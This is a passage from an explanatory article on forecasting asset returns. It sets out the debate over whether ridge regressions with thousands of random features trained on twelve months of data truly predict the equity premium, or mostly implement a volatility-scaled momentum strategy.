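For exchange rates, bagging again avoids most of the accuracy loss from OLS one quarter ahead, but it is still 1% less accurate than the autoregression one quarter ahead and 7% less accurate four quarters ahead. For share prices, bagging is slightly more accurate than the autoregression two quarters ahead, but so is OLS, so the improvement cannot be attributed to shrinkage.

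A no-change forecast might have been harder to beat than the autoregression. If past changes in an exchange rate don't help predict future ones, estimating four lag coefficients from 100 quarters adds about 4% to the MSE, or 2% to the RMSE. A no-change forecast avoids this added error because it estimates nothing.

Stock and Watson include commodity prices in their group of price series and do not report them separately. For that group they forecast the change in inflation rather than the change in price, so their results cannot show whether bagging or shrinkage would beat a no-change forecast for oil or metals. Estimating many coefficients adds error to commodity forecasts too. With 240 months of data, for example, 30 uncorrelated predictors would have to explain about 11% of the variance of price changes for OLS to match a no-change forecast.

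### Thousands of predictors, twelve months of data

So far, adding predictors has mostly made return forecasts worse unless the forecaster shrinks their coefficients heavily. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that a forecaster can do better by using many more predictors than observations. They prove that, under their assumptions, simple models greatly understate how predictable returns are.

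*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) describes their most striking test. It starts with 15 variables, such as the dividend yield, interest rates and last month's return. It then forms random weighted sums of these variables and takes the sine and cosine of each sum to create up to 12,000 new predictors, called random features. A ridge regression uses these to forecast the US equity premium from only the latest 12 months of data. The forecasts produced a successful strategy for timing the stock market, even with almost no ridge penalty.

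Adding random features could help in two ways. It lets the regression approximate more complicated relationships between the 15 variables and returns, and it can increase shrinkage. Ridge with a vanishing penalty selects the smallest coefficients that fit the data perfectly. With more features, more sets of coefficients fit perfectly, so the smallest set can be smaller.

This effect is easy to calculate for P independent, normally distributed predictors with variance 1. With 12 observations, noise in the returns adds 12σ²/(P−13) to the forecast's MSE, which is 1.09σ² for 24 predictors, 0.11σ² for 120 and 0.001σ² for 12,000. But with 12,000 predictors the regression also loses nearly all of the signal, because it captures only a share 12/P of it on average, and the forecast is close to zero. Random features built from 15 variables are strongly related to one another, so a regression on them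 can retain more of the signal.

A trading strategy can succeed even when its forecasts are inaccurate by the usual measure. If the investor's position is proportional to the forecast, dividing every forecast by 100 leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged but can change the R² a lot. The timing results therefore do not directly show that the forecasts had a lower error than the historical mean.

### What the model learns in twelve months

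Nagel argues that the regression learns almost nothing from the 12 returns. Its forecast is a weighted average of them, and the weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to today's. With thousands of random features, this similarity is approximately

exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 variables. A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61 and a distance of 1 gives 0.14.

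With decades of data, the method could find distant months similar to the present and average the returns that followed. When it has only one year of data, the most similar months are usually the latest ones, because dividend yields and interest rates move slowly. The forecast is then high after recent gains and low after recent losses, so trading on it is a momentum strategy. The forecast is also closer to recent returns when volatility is low. If only last month is similar to today, at a distance of 0.5, the forecast is about 0.61 times last month's return. In a calmer period with a distance of 0.25, it is 0.88 times that return, so the investor takes a larger position.

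Nagel tested this explanation in three ways:

- *A simple substitute.* A rule that gives linearly declining weights to the past 12 returns, and takes smaller positions when the predictors are volatile, chose similar positions and performed about as well. It accounted for most of the complex model's abnormal returns.
- *Returns that reverse.* Nagel changed the return data so that gains tended to follow losses. The model kept betting on momentum and lost money.
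- *Predictors without information.* Nagel removed most of the predictors' information about returns but kept their persistence and changes in volatility. The model performed almost as well as before.

The second test is especially damaging, because a model that learned from the returns should have stopped betting on momentum. In an earlier abstract of their paper, Kelly and colleagues attributed much of the gain to predicting recessions, but the tests also point to another explanation. Nagel agrees that the strategy tends to sell shares before recessions, but attributes this to rising volatility in the predictors.

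This criticism applies most strongly to the 12-month window. It does not disprove the theory that large models can forecast well with suitable shrinkage, and longer windows give the method more data to learn from. But Nagel warns that even several decades may be too short to learn a complicated relationship.

### Other objections and the replies

The forecast also changes with each new draw of the random features. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows the same procedure with 600 features and 12 months, and averages over several hundred draws to remove this noise. It uses 600 features because the empirical benefits of complexity disappear beyond about 50 features per observation.

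According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 draws of the random features, so no investor could have earned them by following one strategy. Daniel Buncic showed in 2025 that larger models no longer do better than smaller ones if the forecaster averages the forecasts before measuring performance. Averaging over draws reduces variance much as a random forest does, and it may help small models more because each depends on fewer random features.

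Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. If so, Buncic's result is compatible with a benefit from complexity, but it also means that a forecaster can get that benefit by averaging small models. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity (its number of parameters) from its effective complexity, which shrinkage reduces.

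Both sides now emphasise that a large model can learn little from a short sample. Nagel cites a 2025 paper by Hasan Fallahgoul, which concludes that 12 months are too few to learn complex relationships. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (Chen, Kelly and Malamud, 2025) uses ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable a series truly is. A low out-of-sample R² may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a lack of predictability. But the historical mean can have the lower error until forecasters have enough data to learn the relationship.
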